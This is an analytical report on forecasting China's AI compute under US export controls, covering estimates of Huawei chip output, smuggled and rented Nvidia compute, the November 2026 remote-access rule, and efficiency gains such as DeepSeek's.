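The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can be compared with Epoch AI's later estimates:

| Forecast | Year | Huawei AI chips | Epoch AI's estimate |
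|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 | 800,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 240,000 (1.5 million in all) |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million | 1.5 million |

The official figure looks too low by a factor of four. It might be more accurate if officials were counting only chips with dies made in China, since Huawei had so many dies from TSMC. The near-perfect score for Patel and colleagues (2025) is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis and neither figure is an audited count.

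McGuire also tried an aggressive case of 800,000 chips in 2025, and described it as double the highest public estimate. But SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier. McGuire cites the firm for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, which seems to be its forecast for 2026. The mistake hardly affects the conclusion that Huawei is far behind, because even the aggressive case puts Huawei at about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. A twofold error in estimating Huawei's output does matter a great deal to anyone forecasting how much compute Chinese developers will have.

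The 2026 forecast from Patel and colleagues is the most instructive. They were nearly right about chips with Chinese HBM, but they also predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects almost twice as many, half of them 950PRs. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, overlooking that Huawei could build a chip for the part of the models' work where slower memory matters less.

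### High market share, low total compute

In August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* projected that domestic products would take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market that year. In December 2025, the market research firm had projected about half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The higher projection does not necessarily mean that China no longer needs Nvidia.

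But Chinese makers' market share also rises when imports fall. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025. If that was about 40 percent of the market, the market was about 4.1 million chips. If they deliver the same number in 2026 and imports shrink until the domestic share reaches 90 percent, the market will be 1.65 / 0.9 ≈ 1.8 million chips, less than half its 2025 size. Even if they double their deliveries, a 90 percent share would imply a market of about 3.7 million chips, still smaller than in 2025.

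Imports fell steeply. Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a widening gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply. The domestic share measures dependence on foreign suppliers, while the offset share depends on total supply.

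### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Many analysts think the controls will backfire by giving China a reason to build its own industry. In the best version of this argument, the controls bring Chinese suppliers new customers. For decades Chinese officials urged companies to buy domestic chips and tools, but the companies mostly preferred better foreign ones. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that fear of being cut off changed their minds. It reports that Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. New customers bring revenue, and their complaints help suppliers fix faults.

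Patel and colleagues reply that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls and would continue without them. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and soon after set a target of making 70 percent of the chips China uses by 2025, but reached only about 30 percent. On this view, selling China more Nvidia chips would not slow its chip factories down and would only help its AI developers in the meantime.

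The tool figures are inconclusive. Doug Fuller, an academic whom CSIS cited in 2023, found that Chinese toolmakers' market share rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022, a period almost entirely before the October rule. His figures and the newer ones probably define the market differently, because otherwise the share would have stayed flat for two years after the rule and then jumped. Earlier restrictions on Huawei and SMIC may also have caused some of the rise Fuller found. The memory maker YMTC, for example, had more than 800 people working full time on replacing American suppliers by 2021.

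The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic products, while making the most advanced ones harder to produce. Patel and colleagues estimate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That figure overstates Huawei's loss, because without controls many of its customers would have bought from Nvidia. But the estimate suggests that, in the short run, the shortage of parts has held back Huawei's output far more than extra demand has raised it.

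The balance could change in the 2030s. Chinese scientists have reportedly built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and Huawei plans to stack processor dies in its AI chips from 2030 to make up for its older manufacturing process. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese lithography machines will matter before the end of the decade. Whether the controls sped up this research makes little difference to a forecast that ends in 2028, but a forecast for 2035 would need a separate estimate of how many years earlier the machines will arrive because of the controls.

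## Estimating smuggling and rented compute

Chinese developers who cannot get enough domestic chips can still use the best foreign ones, either by buying chips smuggled into China or by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies keep their customer lists private, so published estimates of smuggled and rented compute differ several-fold. Researchers have been estimating smuggling since 2023, and one early forecast was for a year that has now passed.

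### A forecast for 2025

Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated that smugglers would be able to bring 5,500 advanced AI chips into China in 2025. Their 95% interval ran from 150 to 200,000, and they gave about a 20% chance to more than 25,000. In April 2026, Epoch AI put the number for 2025 at 280,000, with a 90% interval from 110,000 to 751,000. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the central forecast was too low by a factor of about 50.

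The outcome is an estimate, so the size of the forecast's error is uncertain. Based on Epoch AI's figures, there is a little over a 25% chance that the true number was below 200,000, which is inside the forecast's interval. A number near the forecast of 5,500 is much less plausible. US prosecutors allege that a single scheme got $510 million worth of servers into China in April and May 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in Epoch AI's record of that case, those servers would have held about 16,000 chips, roughly three times the forecast for the whole year.

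The forecast's published figures fit a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) almost exactly. That distribution gives a 5 percent chance of at least 110,000 chips and a less than 2 percent chance of at least 280,000. The top of the forecast's interval is more than a thousand times the bottom, but if Epoch AI is right, the interval was still too narrow. In that case, an interval score would penalise the forecast both for the interval's width and for missing the true number.

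Grunewald and Aird's forecast of 5,500 applied only if people linked to China set out to smuggle on a large scale and nobody introduced new measures against smuggling. The first condition evidently held. Any new measures should have reduced smuggling, so they cannot explain why the forecast was too low.

They thought that only hundreds of smuggled chips had reached China in 2023 and correctly expected smuggling to grow, because the controls fixed a performance limit while chips sold elsewhere kept improving. They also expected companies outside China to act as fronts and named ten likely transit countries. In November 2026, the United States singled out five countries for their risk of diversion, and all but Brazil were on that list.

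### Why the number was so low

The 2023 forecast rested on two scenarios for 2025. In one, shell companies bought small quantities from distributors, for a total of about 1,500 chips. In the other, real cloud companies acted as fronts and bought in bulk, for a total of 14,000. Grunewald and Aird settled on 5,500 overall, partly because of a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it seems from a distance. That caution accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the forecast's underestimate. The remaining factor of 20 comes from the bulk-buying scenario itself, which allowed 14,000 chips for all the fronts together, while Epoch AI records about 80,000 in the largest alleged case.

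They could have predicted more smuggling from their own cost estimates. They calculated that buying through fronts would cut the computing power a Chinese buyer got per dollar by only 3 percent if the smugglers merely broke even. According to Epoch AI, resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. With costs that low and prices that high, people will keep entering the business until they run out of chips to divert or the risk becomes too great. An estimate based on how many chips a plausible number of fronts could move leaves out growth in the number and size of the fronts.

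Legal supply also shrank. Grunewald and Aird had listed a smaller legal supply among the causes of smuggling, but they published on 4 October 2023, before the United States changed the incentives to smuggle twice within the forecast period. It tightened its limits shortly after they published and restricted the H20 chip in April 2025.

### Sellers times volume

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Tim Fist built the model, which simulates the same two routes as the 2023 forecast and takes its inputs from press investigations where possible. The median for 2024 is 25 times what Grunewald and Aird had expected for 2025.

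Epoch AI adapted the approach and describes it as the number of sellers in China multiplied by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it takes 38 to 150 sellers, a range that fits newspaper reports of between 70 and 100, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips:

75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips.

Most of the uncertainty is in the number of chips sold per seller, which varies by a factor of almost 60, compared with 4 for the number of sellers. A few large dealers sell far more than the rest, so multiplying the number of sellers by a typical seller's volume gives too low a total. If volumes follow a lognormal distribution over that range, the average is about 2,700 chips, and 75 sellers with independent volumes would together sell about 200,000. But assuming independence makes the range of estimates too narrow, because a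 shortage or crackdown affects all sellers at once. Epoch AI's model therefore combines a shock common to the whole market with differences between sellers.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings from dealers. The stock that sellers claimed implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers may have been offering the same chips, and the figure measures stock on one date rather than a year's sales.

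### Known cases and detection rates

Epoch AI's other method starts from indictments and press investigations. The cases it collected for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of that computing power. The alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers comes to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Another 111,000 seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

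If investigators and journalists find only a fraction d of the smuggled compute, the total is

total = known cases / d.

Epoch AI's main text gives a median of 25 percent for d, with a 90% interval of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives a median of 24.5 percent and an interval of 10 to 60 percent. The right-hand column of the table below includes the further adjustments described after the table.

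| Detection rate | All allegations taken at face value | After discounting the allegations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Allegations may be false, and chips that left a legitimate supply chain may not have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware arrived, and anything from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the middle of each range and the other cases in full leaves

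0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000.

Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate, which reduces the figure to 153,000. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the right-hand column. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the simple calculation nearly reproduces that interval, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate. If the highest detection rate were 60 percent, the low end of the simple calculation would be about 255,000 instead of 190,000. This suggests that the simulation used the range in the text, though other uncertain inputs also widen its interval.

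Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median draws on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch AI thinks drug smuggling is a worse comparison, because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can often trace earlier shipments through the company's records. The choice of analogy is sensible, but it does little to narrow the estimate, which has an interval of 10 to 80 percent.

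The detection rate also probably varies between cases, because a scheme worth billions of dollars should be easier to notice than a dealer with a few dozen chips. Suppose investigators find half of the compute moved by schemes as large as the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, but only a tenth of the rest. The total implied by the discounted cases then falls from 610,000 to about 500,000, split almost equally between large and small schemes.

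The detection rate also depends on how hard officials look. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably earned more than twice what the agency spent on enforcing export controls in a year. The agency's total budget was $191 million in 2025, and the White House has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. With the larger budget, the agency would presumably uncover more cases, and a forecaster who kept dividing by 25 percent would mistake better enforcement for more smuggling. Delays in disclosure cause the opposite error, because known cases always understate smuggling in the latest year. For example, the agency had stopped some Supermicro shipments long before prosecutors made their allegations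 public.

Public records alone give a very low minimum estimate of smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought. The shipments are worth about half a percent of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

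### Combining the two methods

Epoch AI's count of sellers, scaled up to account for chips that bypass the open market, gives a cumulative total of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The known cases give 530,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI averaged simulated draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the known cases. With that weighting, an average of the medians would have been below 615,000. Averaging draws gives a higher median because both distributions have long upper tails, so a very large draw from either one pulls the result up. It also narrows the interval, which is appropriate when two estimates have independent errors. These errors are not fully independent, since several cases appear in the evidence for both estimates, so the true uncertainty is probably closer to that of either method alone.

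Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000. Its own interval leaves a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000, and that chance is higher if the estimate relies only on known cases. If no Megaspeed chips and half of the Supermicro hardware reached China, the known cases would add up to about 100,000, and the estimated total would stay below 300,000 if the detection rate was high.

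ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 is about a third lower than Epoch AI's. The two estimates differ more in the types of chips they assume than in the number. For 2025, Epoch AI's comparison lists 216,000 chips for ChinaTalk and 280,000 for Epoch AI, but Epoch AI assumes that about half were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each worth roughly 2.5 H100s. For 2024, ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

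The three estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement is only weak confirmation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed its ranges for sellers and volumes. The estimates also depend on a handful of cases. For example, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public.

### Nvidia's denials

For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. Reuters recalls his remark that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. Smugglers send servers as freight through intermediary companies, so a system's size does not rule out smuggling. Nvidia's defenders reply that it may have had no verified evidence and cannot follow every product after a sale. That is a fair defence of the company's honesty, but when a seller has few means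 of checking, its lack of verified cases is weak evidence about the volume of smuggling. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and it opposed a bill that would have made location checks compulsory.

Nvidia's own inspections provided some of the most important evidence against the denials. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's entire estimate for the case is this gap of 50,000 processors. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as equipment in storage or in transit. US and Singaporean authorities are still investigating, and the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

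The case also shows that sales data can give the wrong location for chips. Singapore's prime minister said the chips Megaspeed bought never entered Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. A forecaster who located chips by the buyer's address would have put them in the wrong country even before any diversion. Location data may improve, because Nvidia said at the end of November that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where their chips are.

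### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Until November 2026, renting was mostly legal, so there are few court cases to count. The main estimates are based on announced deals or on the total stock that anyone could rent. King used both. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and removed sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing power, which left 16 million. She then subtracted what cloud companies had set aside for leading US AI developers, which left 11 million, and lowered the figure to 9 million after examining smaller buyers more closely.

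The upper bound of 9 million would be right only if Chinese companies rented every available chip in the world. King's lower bound of 670,000 comes from reported deals, and she thinks the truth is probably near it if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million includes an allowance for undiscovered deals. A forecaster should therefore put most of the probability between roughly 600,000 and 2 million, rather than spread it evenly up to 9 million.

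The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is 37,500 H100-equivalents, and 18 such deals would account for King's lower bound. Carnegie adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity in contracts of five to seven years. If those contracts stay in force, some of the compute that Chinese customers will rent in 2028 is already reserved.

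Forecasters can also estimate rented compute from data centres' electricity capacity, which is measured in megawatts. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Some of that capacity may power ordinary web servers, or no servers at all if the building is unfinished. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, each megawatt devoted entirely to AI can run about 700 of them. Multiplying the leased megawatts by 700 therefore gives an upper limit on the number of H100s, and a closer estimate requires knowing what fraction of the capacity powers AI chips.

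EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security gave no estimate of the total amount of rented compute when it announced the rule. Better figures may come from Malaysia, where the trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

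The bureau used to say that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules. The new rule covers it indirectly, by regulating how the chips are used. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers access by those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

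The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the same figure. 750 H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of a 10²⁶-operation training run. The limit applies to a single data centre or several that share their work. Rentals below the limit remain legal. They provide enough compute for a small company or for running a model with few users, but far too little to train a leading model.

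Besides direct rentals, the rule covers companies that use the chips to train or supply models for Chinese customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier has to ask about a data centre's customers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the authorities will presume the supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre refuses to answer. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports on what it receives.

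The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Providers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. Companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run these systems on a huge scale, so a forecaster cannot assume that the rule will cut them off from every chip they rent.

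The initial loss from the rule is therefore smaller than the total amount of rented compute. Suppose Chinese companies rent 1 million H100-equivalents, of which 10 percent is below the limit and another 20 percent runs recommender systems. That leaves 700,000. The loss is 525,000 if the bureau licenses a quarter of these and 700,000 if it licenses none. The shares are guesses, but they illustrate which facts a forecaster needs. The licensing share may be the hardest to predict, given how far the United States loosened its policy on the H200.

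The rule might also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked them. Congress had not passed the bill. Forecasts for late 2027 should give some probability to a ruling that suspends the restriction, though data centres that want to keep buying American chips may comply even if they think the rule is unlawful.

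### First effects

The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* first reported Moonshot's cancelled lease in Indonesia. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) adds that the company had agreed to pay about half of the price upfront, when 15 percent is typical. Moonshot was thus willing to pay about $75 million upfront, roughly $50 million more than usual, to secure the chips.

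The lease was small compared with total rented compute. At the price per chip in Tencent's deal, $150 million would rent about 1,900 chips, or roughly 4,700 H100-equivalents. B300s may cost more, and the two contracts may differ in length, but even twice that number would be only about 1 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented compute. The chips were not due to start running until 2027, so the cancellation reduced expected growth without affecting current use. Projects still under construction are the easiest to abandon, so early news of cancellations will probably overstate how quickly existing rentals end.

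Landlords are also reacting. DayOne, a data-centre company, told its lenders that it was ending contracts with a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed that had rented 18 megawatts, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). That could power about 13,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Megaspeed's blacklisting is enough to explain the decision, so the decision is weak evidence of the rule's effect, although landlords have become more wary of such tenants since the rule came out. The chips' owner can still move them to another building, and DayOne can let the space to someone else.

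### From renting to smuggling

*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026), published on 6 November, described the company's search for rented Nvidia chips in Europe. Four days later, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a deal for 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, Moonshot was using smuggled chips at home while seeking legal compute abroad. The new rule applies in Europe as well as in Indonesia, so it makes renting chips legally harder everywhere without making smuggled chips harder to use.

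Chinese developers could rent the newest chips at close to the world price, which limited what they would pay a smuggler. When large rentals end, some of these developers will bid for smuggled chips. Chinese law does not forbid selling them, and buyers in China face little of the legal risk that smugglers abroad face.

Something similar seems to have happened in 2025. After the United States restricted the H20 in April, the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China in about three months. Epoch AI estimates that this was 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. China had imported 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s over roughly five quarters, which is also 44,000 a quarter. Smuggling therefore matched the lost imports in computing power, but it provided less than a sixth of their memory bandwidth, the H20's main attraction, even if every smuggled chip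 was a B200. Some of this smuggling would have happened without the restriction, so the share of the lost imports that it offset was lower on both measures. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted the restriction in July, which supports the idea that buyers switch between legal and smuggled chips.

Unlike the H20 restriction, the November rule also makes smuggling harder, through the licences for Southeast Asia and the checks on customers. Higher demand and tighter supply both raise the price of smuggled chips, but tighter supply reduces the number smuggled, so that number could fall even as demand rises. The outcome depends heavily on the chips already in Southeast Asia, which a new licence requirement for imports does not remove. Owners who lose their Chinese tenants and find no others will be under pressure to sell.

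Even a large increase in smuggling might replace little of the lost rental. If the rule ends rentals of 600,000 H100-equivalents and a tenth of that demand moves to smuggled chips, smugglers would have to supply 60,000 more, which would raise smuggling an eighth above Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. A model that estimates each route separately would leave out this shift in demand from rental to smuggling. Smuggled chips are also a more lasting source of compute than rented ones, because the US government can end a lease in 90 days but has no way to recall a chip from a Chinese data centre.

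Rental prices for Nvidia chips in China may show the change before any estimate of quantities does. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that the chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States, which doesn't suggest a severe shortage at the time. If the price in China climbs well above the American price after February 2027, smugglers and domestic chipmakers are not filling the gap.

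## Estimating gains from efficiency and from learning from stronger models

A developer short of chips can improve its methods or train its model on a stronger model's answers. Developers also improve their methods when their access to chips is unrestricted, so the hard part is estimating how much of the improvement a restriction caused.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine chips and methods in a single quantity:

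effective compute = physical compute × efficiency.

Efficiency starts at 1 for the methods of a chosen date. If new methods reach the same capability with a third of the operations, it rises to 3.

Suppose a restricted developer has 20 units of compute, its rival has 100, and neither gets more chips. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the restricted developer reaches 100 effective units after ln 5 / ln 3 years, or about 18 months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, this takes about 11 months. The restricted developer can then train the model its rival could train at the start.

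By then the rival has moved on. If both gain equally at the threefold rate, they have 60 and 300 effective units after a year, still a ratio of five, and the lag stays at 18 months. In practice both also add chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, which shortens the lag to ln 5 / ln(5 × efficiency growth):

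| Efficiency growth per year, for both | Lag with fixed chips | Lag if both also add chips fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18 months | 7 months |
| 6 times | 11 months | 6 months |

The lag in months therefore shrinks when everyone's methods improve faster, even though the restricted developer has closed none of the gap in compute. That gap closes only if the developer's efficiency grows faster than its rival's. If the developer's efficiency grows sixfold a year and its rival's grows threefold, the ratio halves each year and the gap disappears in 2.3 years.

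*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising compute efficiency. An access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and a performance effect raises the performance that a given budget can buy. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Almost anyone could then afford to do it, but the same kind of progress let the biggest spenders train models that nobody could train before. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to keep reaching new capabilities first.

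They allow for exceptions. When a task has a performance ceiling, as reading handwritten digits does, the leader runs out of room to improve and others catch up. Leaders that keep their methods secret, however, gain more than their followers. The ceiling can mislead forecasters, because a restricted developer will appear to catch up on a nearly solved benchmark whatever it does.

### How fast efficiency grows

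Most estimates come from lists of past models, their training compute and their test scores. The most cited, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its result as the compute needed halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. That range is probably the source of the "2-6x" in the *International AI Safety Report*.

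Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the 2024 study's estimate and later ones. It gives a much wider interval for the 2024 study, calculated from updated data. The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Estimate | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
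| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 16 to 60 times | |

The data are thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of the sixfold estimate, also compared individual models with earlier ones that they matched using less compute, and found efficiency gains ranging from 2 to 400 times a year. A single pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be more than 200 million times.

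MIRI's figure is high partly because it tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and such models can learn from stronger ones that already exist. The figure is a reasonable guide to how quickly a follower can repeat what a leader has done, but a poor guide to how quickly the leader advances.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of this growth comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, though he says he is relying mainly on experience. If he is right, a restricted developer could get part of the gain by buying or copying data.

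### Progress that a restriction causes

Luckily, a forecaster estimating an offset share doesn't need to know the general rate. Suppose a restriction cuts a developer from 100 units of compute to 20. General progress multiplies efficiency by g with or without the restriction, so the developer would have had 100g effective units. If scarcity pushes it to adopt methods that multiply its efficiency by a further factor k, it has 20gk. Then

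offset share = (20gk − 20g) / 80g = (k − 1) / 4.

The general rate, g, cancels out. If k is 1.5, the offset share is 12.5 percent, and full recovery requires k = 5. With g = 3 and k = 1, effective compute rises from 20 to 60 in a year. The true offset share is zero, but counting all progress as adaptation would treat this rise as recovering half of the lost 80 units.

A method that scarcity induced may also fail to shorten the lag. If the developer publishes it, the rival can use it too.

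### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of scarce compute leading to greater efficiency. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on its V3 model reports 2.788 million GPU-hours of training on Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the same figure for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. It puts OpenAI's comparable model, o1, ten times higher, but calls this a speculative guess.

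DeepSeek had plenty of hardware by most companies' standards. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before the first export controls. SemiAnalysis later estimated that the two companies had a further 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The H100s, if DeepSeek had them, were never legal to sell in China. Ten thousand H800s could have done V3's final training run in 12 days, so the $5.6 million figure for that run is a small part of what the model cost.

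Several of V3's techniques save compute or data traffic. V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of the model's parameters for each token. It also does much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take half as many bytes to store and send as 16-bit ones. The H800's weakness was its slow connections to other chips, and here DeepSeek's choices do seem to respond to the controls. Tensor parallelism splits each calculation across several chips and keeps them constantly exchanging data. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists it among the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 but not among those behind V3. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with slow connections.

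A shortage of compute may also encourage efficiency gains. Epoch AI suggests that a developer short of compute has more reason to try an unproven method that might save a lot of it, while a developer with much larger training runs loses more if the method fails.

It seems more likely that DeepSeek would have done most of this anyway. Trading firms like High-Flyer compete on speed, and High-Flyer's engineers had spent years getting more out of their data centres. Researchers were using mixtures of experts by 2017. US companies had already found some of DeepSeek's methods without publishing them, and were soon adapting others. If a method is worth using even for a company that can buy any chip, it was probably worth developing for DeepSeek too. CSIS concludes that the efficiency gains were in line with the existing trend and that the surprise was that a Chinese company made them.

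The size of DeepSeek's saving doesn't show how much the chip restrictions contributed to it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many GPU hours as V3, and performed no better. General progress in the five months between the two releases would explain a factor of 1.6 if efficiency grows threefold a year, or 2.7 if it grows tenfold, which leaves a factor of four to seven. But that remainder includes every difference between DeepSeek and Meta in design, data and skill. Isolating the effect of the restrictions would require knowing how efficient DeepSeek would have been with unrestricted chips.

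The workarounds for slow connections are the clearest induced gain, and they mostly recovered performance lost to the restriction. For a developer in DeepSeek's position, a k of 1 to 1.5 seems a sensible central range, with some probability of a higher value. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money, so he evidently didn't think efficiency had replaced those chips. V3 is also weak evidence about the 2023 controls, which limited computing power itself.

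### Whether efficiency gains need compute

If researchers need large computers to find better methods, restricting chips also slows the progress that might offset the restriction. To test this, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, and estimated the operations and hardware used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation.

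Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. Limiting researchers to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

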